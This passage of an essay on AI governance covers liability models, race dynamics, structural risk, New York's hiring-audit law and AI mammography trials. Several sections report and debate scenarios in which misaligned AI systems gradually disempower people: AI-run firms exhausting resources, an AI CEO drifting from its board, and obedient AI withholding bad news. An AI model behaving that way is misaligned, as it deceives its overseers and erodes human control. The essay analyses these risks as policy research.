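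Public bodies fit the model badly because they don't keep a profit. If a benefits office has to compensate people whose payments it wrongly stopped, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who chose the software may hardly notice. The model also leaves out races between AI developers or between countries.

The model also depends on everyone knowing the size of the harm. With a new AI system, the deployer often has the best information and a reason to report a low figure. Suppose it persuades a regulator that carelessness causes harm of only 25, which moderate care would reduce to 20. Spending 10 to prevent 5 would be wasteful, so the regulator would conclude that requiring no care was best for everyone. The deployer would then get the rule it wanted without disputing what the public interest is.

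## Why the answer changes when the whole society is the unit

Some harms do not fit the liability model, which traces every harm to a deployer that could have prevented it by taking more care. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes these structural risks from misuse and accidents by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent them. Changing what a malicious person wants or can get hold of can prevent misuse, and making an engineer more careful or competent can prevent an accident. Changing one person or organisation does little to reduce a structural risk, because the others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

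Suppose AI that analyses sensor data lets country A track country B's missile submarines. Country B can no longer be sure it could retaliate, so in a crisis it might strike first even if it only wants to defend itself. The software works as intended, nobody has misused it, and country A's navy, which deployed it, has the capability it wanted. Governance that only helped the navy choose, test and operate the software well would have made the public less safe.

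What looks like an ordinary accident can also have structural causes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think regulation and liability can ease such pressure within a country, if regulators have the money and skill to apply them. No authority can impose such rules between countries.

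The Uber crash was both an accident and a product of incentives, so structural risk is not a neat category. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a category limited to risks with especially important structural causes would have "vague boundaries". For any harm, it is probably more useful to ask how much would have changed if the deployer had behaved better and its rivals had not.

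### A choice that depends on a forecast

The advice in Dafoe's 2020 essay depends on a forecast. It is to help the leading developers if a few groups will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and to work on wider institutions if the risks are diffuse.

The best place to work on reducing AI risk can depend on how likely it is that a few groups will decide the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's work inside a leading AI company cuts the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points if a few groups decide the outcome, and by nothing if the risk is diffuse. Suppose also that a year's work on wider institutions cuts it by 1 point if the risk is diffuse, and by nothing if a few groups decide. If p is the probability that a few groups decide, working at the company is better when 2p > 1 − p, or p is above one third. Two people who care only about the public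 could therefore reach different conclusions. Someone who puts p at 0.4 would expect to reduce the risk more by joining the company, and someone who puts it at 0.3 would expect to reduce it more by working on wider institutions.

Advising an AI company therefore doesn't show whose interests a person is trying to serve. An AI company also has a reason to promote the forecast that makes it look worth helping. The third test of coherence is whether a strategist can tell in advance whom a proposal serves, and that judgement can be no more reliable than the strategist's forecast of AI.

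The calculation leaves out how the two kinds of work affect each other. Helping one company may make its rivals rush, while Dafoe points out that reducing competition leaves less for safety research to achieve. He recommends a diverse portfolio because nobody knows which forecast is right. Both forecasts partly fit the present, since a few companies hold the strongest models while many employers, hospitals and agencies use weaker ones.

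### Whether competition erodes safety

Dafoe's essay also claims that intense competition pushes people to sacrifice safety, or anything else they value, if that helps them win. One reader objected that competition often improves safety, because buyers of cars and baby products will pay for it. In this reader's view, competition makes AI less safe only because unsafe AI harms third parties, and AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

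Dafoe replied that a race can make companies take too much risk even if they bear all of it themselves. Whatever one company does to raise its chance of winning lowers its rival's chance, so both put too much into winning.

A standard model of a contest supports him. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses how much risk to accept, measured by the expected cost to itself. Its chance of winning is its share of the total risk taken by both. If the companies choose x₁ and x₂, the first one's expected profit is 100 × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁. In equilibrium both choose 25, because at that point one more unit of risk costs a company 1 and adds about one percentage point to its chance of winning, which is also worth about 1.

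| Risk each company accepts | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|
| Both 25 | 25 |
| Both 12.5 | 37.5 |
| One 12.5, the other 25 | 20.8 for the cautious company, 41.7 for the other |

Both companies would gain if they halved their risk together, but either would lose if it did so alone. With four companies, each would accept a risk of 18.75, so the total would rise from 50 to 75. No bystander suffers in any of these cases.

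Dafoe is therefore right that competition can do damage without harming third parties. But the harm each company does to its rival is itself an externality, so the reader was right to blame an externality and wrong only in assuming that third parties must bear it. The reader was also right that harm to third parties is what should worry everyone else. If only the companies are at risk, a limit on risk-taking mainly serves them, and customers might oppose it if the race brought them cheaper products. Now suppose each unit of risk also harms bystanders by 2. Halving the risk then benefits each company by 12.5 and bystanders by 50, so the same limit serves both deployers and the public. Each company would still prefer a limit that bound only its rival, as with the ten banks that share a reputation.

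Customers may not want the safety that competition could give them. Carmakers took decades to fit seat belts as standard, but according to one reader, Ford had offered them for $27 and only 2% of buyers took them. Ford was giving its customers what they wanted, but their choice also affected their passengers, who had no say in it.

### When every company's AI serves its owner

A race can end with a winner, but competition between companies usually goes on indefinitely. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about where that could lead:

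1. Companies buy software that manages staff and recommends more profitable decisions than managers do.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. Automated companies trade mostly with one another, because they strike deals faster, and eventually need nothing from companies that people run.
4. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm.
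5. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not. By then people depend on the companies too much to stop them.

Critch retells the story twice, and the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the other, banks automate themselves instead of falling out of use, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones and then loosen their own. He calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, whoever is leading.

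Critch wants to make each AI system care about human survival and also to reduce the competitive pressure on companies. To reduce that pressure, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him develop the concept, recommends looking at the whole market, including monopolies, regulation, regulatory capture and unions, rather than at particular firms. Such processes can also be good, and Critch's example is Hadfield and Clark's proposal for competing private regulators, which he thinks would help protect society no matter how fast the technology spread.

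Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI do what people want), objected that the story works only if the companies' AI systems are badly misaligned. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would explain to the board where things were heading. It would also keep enough resources to look after the shareholders, which need not take much. Christiano estimated that if the average saver reinvested 99% of income and one group only 95%, the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

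Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to check in less often, because the meetings slowed the company. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but they would fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. He also thought that ignoring human values would bring a larger early advantage than Christiano expected. To Christiano, an AI that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

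Part of this dispute is over the word "alignment". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and Christiano asks whether a system is aligned enough to tell its owner about an approaching disaster. The rest is about what happens after the warning. Both companies in the contest above could know exactly how the race was harming them and still be unable to stop it alone. Christiano's objection therefore holds only if owners or governments can act together on a warning. Another participant thought they could, because the major powers are strong enough to force a slowdown and few enough to strike a bargain, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

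Critch also assumes that the most efficient companies win quickly. A later reviewer who admired the essay thought this was its weak point, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation. Both would slow the process Critch describes, and perhaps make it avoidable, but the pressure to automate would remain.

Even if Christiano is right, an honest AI warns its owner, and most people don't own a large company. Shareholders would have strong reason to act if they learned that their companies were about to exhaust the drinking water, but less reason if the companies were only making everybody else poorer.

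### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to states and culture as well as the economy. People influence these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that the systems can't work without them. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep many people content. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. However, Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them.

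If AI did most of the work, states and companies would need people less, and no single deployer would be responsible for that change. A benefits office that replaces half its clerks with software may pay honest claimants faster, but it also loses people who might have refused to apply an unlawful rule or told a journalist about it. An assessment of one office could reasonably ignore that loss. But if every office, court and police force does the same, hardly anyone is left who could refuse. Work that makes AI easier to deploy could then benefit each organisation and its clients while weakening the public's control over all of them.

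Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage restraint. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind, and people stop learning skills that AI will soon replace. At first this may bring economic growth, less crime and better services. In the milder outcome, people stay well off but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's personal estimate, from 2024, of a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. In 2021 his own estimate for a similar scenario was 10% or more.

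Fixing the problem in one part of society can move it to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody would have to be poor, but citizens would depend on the state for money and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because companies would have reason to evade them and countries that adopted them alone might lose power to others. They admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

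### Whether the owners would lose power too

The most common objection is that some people would keep control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, points out that people would still own the capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. It adds that presidents and the heads of AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and that there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. If AI is aligned, its author thinks everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, another critic asked for a concrete story of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more AI.

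Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. Someone else pointed out that Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and that later kings gave up power partly because they remembered this. That history is closer to a violent takeover by AI than to a gradual loss of influence.

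The objection is a convincing reply to the claim that everybody would lose power, but the public has little reason to be reassured by it. If everybody lost power, the people who own and run deployers would lose it too, so they would share the public's interest in preventing this. If power became concentrated, some of those people would gain what everyone else lost. The interests of deployers and the public therefore differ most in the outcome the critics consider more likely.

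The critics also rely on AI to give good warnings and help people coordinate. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors doubted that even fully aligned AI representatives would be enough. Local governments in an arms race might each send a brilliant AI diplomat, and the diplomats might find new ways to make threats instead of ways to make peace. The co-author was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. A LessWrong commenter worried that AI that satisfies foolish preferences won't make anyone wiser. An obedient AI might not mention bad news to an owner who prefers not to hear it.

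Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios portray a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and fear that AI surveillance and automated security forces would defeat it. The public could therefore still lose the conflict that Jedlička gives reasons to expect.

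Perhaps society can wait to respond until the problem is easier to see. The notes favour this because people will know more by then and will have better AI to help them. Waiting makes sense for a measure like a tax on AI profits, provided that voters can still get one passed. It makes less sense for protecting the right to strike or officials' ability to refuse orders, because these lose their force as machines take over the work. The notes also say that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since it might govern better than people do. Claimants might well agree if it judged their cases more accurately, but they would still want a way to dismiss it if it stopped doing so.

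### One reform at three levels

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, distinguishes levels at which people make decisions. They make everyday decisions at the operational level and the rules for those decisions at the collective-choice level. At the constitutional level, they decide who may make those rules and how to change them. Applying this scheme to organisations that use AI is a reconstruction.

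Suppose a government lets an employers' association certify hiring software, so that employers no longer have to test it themselves:

| Level | Decision | What the reform does | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Which software to use and whom to reject | Employers skip their own tests | Employers, and applicants if the association tests better than employers did |
| Collective choice | What certified software must achieve | The association writes the standard | Employers |
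| Constitutional | Who may write the standard, and for how long | The association loses the job after three years unless parliament renews it | The public |

Someone who studied only the first year's rejections might find that everybody was better off. If parliament then gave the association the job permanently, everyday hiring might not change at first, but the public would lose its easiest chance to correct the standard. Employers might also accept a costly operational reform, such as a yearly audit, in return for seats on the board that writes the rules.

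Some evidence supports letting those closest to a problem write the rules. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom cited large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users. But farmers who ruin a shared canal lose their own water, whereas employers who certify a biased hiring filter mostly harm applicants. A board on which applicants' groups also had votes would be a closer parallel to the irrigation systems.

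The three-year limit protects the public only if ending the arrangement is still practical when parliament votes. By then, employers may have dismissed the recruiters who knew how to read applications, and the labour ministry may have nobody left who can test the software. Parliament could still end the arrangement, but that might stop much of the country's hiring.

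## What happens when deployers must disclose, audit or pay

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor test their automated hiring tools for bias every year. The city's experience is the best available evidence on whether such a law leads to fixes in the software or only gives employers a certificate.

Nearly all the evidence from New York concerns whether employers comply with the law, for instance by publishing an audit, rather than whether applicants fare better, for instance because fewer of them lose a job to a biased score. Either can change without the other. An employer could publish an audit that shows severe bias and keep using the tool. Another could quietly drop a biased tool and publish nothing, which might help applicants without leaving any trace.

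### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an audit of it that is no more than a year old
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess

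The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

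Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women above the median score, a ratio of 0.33. With 16 people in one group and 12 in the other, chance could explain much of that gap. But an employer with thousands of applicants could publish the same figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

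The law relies on publicity to put pressure on employers. Applicants who dislike the results can apply elsewhere, and lawyers or federal regulators can investigate. The notice to candidates must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the city's rules do not require employers to provide one. An applicant who distrusts the software may therefore be able to avoid it only by withdrawing.

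### How employers can decide that the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives a CV filter's score 40% of the weight and nothing else more than 30%. If another employer used the same filter but gave the score and an interview 40% each, the law wouldn't apply, even though the filter might treat applicants identically. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't see the weights.

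In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured what the public could see a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' finds and emailing the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leans toward employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

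The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers may have used no such tool, or may have judged that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have hidden an audit or put it where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool.

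Another employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This is the clearest sign in the study that the law changed an employer's behaviour. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly the company's recruiters judged them compared with the tools, and no law makes employers publish figures on their recruiters' bias.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, so with a 1% chance of paying that much, the expected cost of not publishing is less than $5,500. A published audit that shows bias could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If a law requires disclosure but leaves employers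 open to lawsuits over what they disclose, they will mostly publish favourable audits.

### What the published audits measure

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to find every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, often with some automated processing.

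Employers do publish some unflattering numbers. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, whereas Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. These figures are closer than they look, because the first counts audits, and one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios for different combinations of race and sex. Gerchick and colleagues also had an extra year of audits.

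But the numbers are hard to interpret even when an employer has followed the rules, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.8, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio would be 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8 under the first, extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

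The prescribed measure can also miss the decision that matters to applicants. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. An invented example with 100 men and 100 women shows the difference:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
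| Score high enough for an interview | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The audit would report perfect equality, while men got three quarters of the interviews.

Some audits barely concern the employer's own hiring. Employers may pool their data with data from other users of the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In some of these, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so such an audit would find little bias even if the real tool was biased.

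The city bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but employers still choose and pay them. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool. That could mean the tools were good, clients hid the failures, or the auditor was lenient. Wright and colleagues note that research on air pollution has found fabricated data from regulated firms and third-party auditors.

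Comparing successive audits of the same tool might show whether the law has led to fairer software. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without a version number, readers also can't tell whether a higher ratio came from better software or a different set of applicants.

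### How the city enforced the law

The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce this law, which works poorly because applicants who don't know that software scored them have no reason to complain. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her agency, which enforces the law, had not received many complaints. She said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources for this work. She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

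In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the agency's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. When state auditors called the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. City officials had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

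Those 17 possible breaches of Local Law 144 don't necessarily involve biased tools. A company might have left out a required date while treating its applicants fairly. The Comptroller's audit shows that the city was missing violations, but it can't show how many applicants lost out on a job because of them.

According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a briefing for employers from a pro-business legal group, the agency also did not consistently use the city's technology office when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has committed, among other things, to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. That could matter more than better hotline routing, because officials would no longer have to take an employer's word that the law doesn't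 apply.

Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the New York City agency responsible for enforcement at about the start of 2026, with a bigger budget and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

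The definition that lets employers opt out looks likely to stay. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists planned changes to the chapter that contains the hiring-tool rules, but none to the rules themselves. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees. The study might produce some evidence on outcomes, but only for one large public employer.

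Other states regulate this differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. An Illinois employer can't satisfy that law by publishing a bad result. It must also tell employees that it uses AI, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. Under that law, using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination claim, but courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Testing could therefore help a Connecticut employer in court, whereas a New York employer has reason to fear that its published audit will be used against it. Connecticut's approach gives employers a better reason to look for bias, although a superficial test might impress a court too.

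### Who pays for a biased hiring tool

New York puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors that train and maintain the models. The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is about whether the vendor can be liable as well. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software helped to reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she gave preliminary permission for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the case had not yet settled whether vendors can face such claims.

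Vendor liability could help applicants a lot, because a vendor that fixes its model fixes it for every customer. It could also make employers less careful, as with the hospital that shares liability with a developer. The case doesn't yet show which effect is larger. Vendors may already be testing more because of the lawsuit, or writing contracts that move the cost to employers, and outsiders would see little of either.

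Even when liability is clear, some kinds of bias are easier to prove than others. Wright and colleagues describe what they call the first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which ended in a 2023 settlement with the federal employment regulator over software that rejected all older applicants. A fixed age limit like that is much easier to detect than a model that gives older people slightly lower scores. To prove that such a model discriminates, applicants usually rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Mills reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing this doctrine contradicts the main US law against job discrimination. If federal agencies stop pursuing such cases, New York employers will have less reason to worry about publishing a low impact ratio on their websites.

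### The verdict against Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was looking for his dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by the roadside, and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury put the harm at about $129 million and blamed the driver for two thirds of it and Tesla for one third, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company said it would appeal.

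The victims had not bought anything from Tesla, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer car. The verdict shows that a company can be held liable to such people even when someone else was mostly at fault. Tesla was the developer and the driver was a private person, so the case is weaker evidence about employers or hospitals that use a product somebody else made.

Whether the verdict will deter carelessness depends on how often such cases succeed. Tesla's bill of about $243 million is nearly twice the harm the jury found. If only one comparable crash in ten led to a similar award, Tesla would pay for about 19% of the harm on average. The deployer in the earlier liability model takes care only if it pays for at least a quarter. Most injured people settle or never sue, and settlements are often secret, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share Tesla actually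 pays.

A fall in crashes after August 2025 would not prove that the verdict worked, either. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, after an investigation by the federal safety regulator. It also keeps changing its software for commercial reasons. To isolate the effect of the verdict, a researcher would need to compare Tesla with a similar carmaker that did not expect to face such a jury. But the verdict was public, so any carmaker could expect one like it.

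### California's freeway ban

California can restrict Waymo, the robotaxi company, without waiting for someone to be hurt, because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

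Complying with this kind of rule guarantees part of the outcome, because driverless Waymos that stay off freeways can't hurt anyone there. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, which California couldn't require. The order may have caused that, or the incidents may have alarmed Waymo's own engineers. New York has no comparable power over hiring software, since employers don't need a permit to use it.

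The ban's effect on public safety is harder to judge, because passengers still have to travel some other way. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If its cars were equally safe on freeways, a long ban would put people into more dangerous vehicles.

Waymo produced this comparison itself and has an interest in the result, which depends heavily on which human drivers count as comparable. An average over all its driving also doesn't show how its cars handle a closed freeway, which was California's concern. Still, outsiders can check the figure against the police reports and insurance claims that follow injury crashes. Even if the 82% is right, it doesn't show how much of Waymo's safety is due to the permit system, because nobody knows how carefully the company would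 drive without one.

### Why so few studies measure the effect

Few studies measure what audit, disclosure or liability rules for AI have done for the people affected. Wright and colleagues say that researchers can't know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

Researchers would usually compare applicants in New York with applicants somewhere similar, before and after the law. Suppose the impact ratio for women rose from 0.80 to 0.88 in New York and from 0.80 to 0.85 in nearby Newark. The law might then explain the extra 0.03. But this comparison needs ratios that employers in New York had no duty to publish before July 2023, and that employers in Newark still have no duty to publish. Many large employers also use the same software in both cities. If the law led a vendor to improve its model, applicants in Newark would benefit too,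 and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

Hidden use makes this worse, because a researcher who can't tell which employers use a covered tool can only look at all employers together. If the law affected 5% of employers and raised their ratios by 0.1, the overall average would rise by 0.005, which would be very hard to detect. Looking only at employers that publish audits doesn't help either, because those with good results have more reason to publish.

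Researchers have also paid more attention to models than to how organisations use them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes deployment issues, such as medical and financial uses or misinformation. These figures are approximate because the sorting relied partly on keywords and a language model, and they leave out older kinds of hiring software. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives and partly to companies not sharing data on how their systems behave in use.

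They want companies to give outside researchers access to that data, and think this will probably require a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a company that discloses it. In hiring, a safe harbour would remove employers' main reason to hide a bad audit. Researchers could then find out whether audits help applicants, but applicants turned down because of a biased tool might not be able to use the evidence in court.

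## What happens when organisations change how they use AI

Breast screening is a good place to check whether a change in how an organisation uses AI helps the people it serves, because doctors eventually find out which patients had cancer. New York's hiring law leaves comparable outcomes hidden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI.

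### One radiologist or two

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent it to one radiologist or to two, depending on the score. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
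| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports both that figure and the detection rates. The screening programme saved scarce staff time and found more cancers with no more false alarms, so both the deployer and the women screened gained.

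How much the women gained is less certain. The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more cancers, which would then appear between screenings. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This range rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but is too wide to show an improvement. Screening with AI also found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening with no harm from the delay, or might never have caused trouble. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

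The trial tested a model together with a way of organising radiologists' work, so its result applies to the combination. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the way the work is organised matters. The researchers ran one AI tool on the mammograms of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland and compared 17 ways of using it. Two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, other readers looked again. This happened 1,345 times and led to 55 recalls, which found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. The researchers simulated most of the other arrangements from the same data.

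| How the hospital uses the tool | Cancers found | Women recalled | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check on women whom both readers cleared | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader see no problem | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| The last arrangement plus the extra check | +11 | −0.8% | Up to −31% |

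The AI's threshold for suspicion also differs between some of these rows. A hospital short of radiologists might be tempted by the 44% saving even though it would mean a missed cancer, while its patients would presumably want the extra check. The last arrangement gives each side most of what it wants. A regulator that approved the tool without looking at how hospitals used it would therefore have done very little to determine who benefits.

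The simulations assume that radiologists would read just as carefully if they knew AI might replace their colleague. The tool could not read roughly a tenth of the mammograms. Some of the authors held posts at companies with a stake in the tool, although the analysis took place in a workspace separate from the vendor.

### Robodebt and the checks that failed

Public bodies also deploy automated systems. Australia's welfare administration was subject to far more legal checks than most companies are, yet its robodebt scheme made unlawful demands on more than 400,000 people from 2015 to 2019. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, so it is evidence about automated decisions in general rather than AI specifically.

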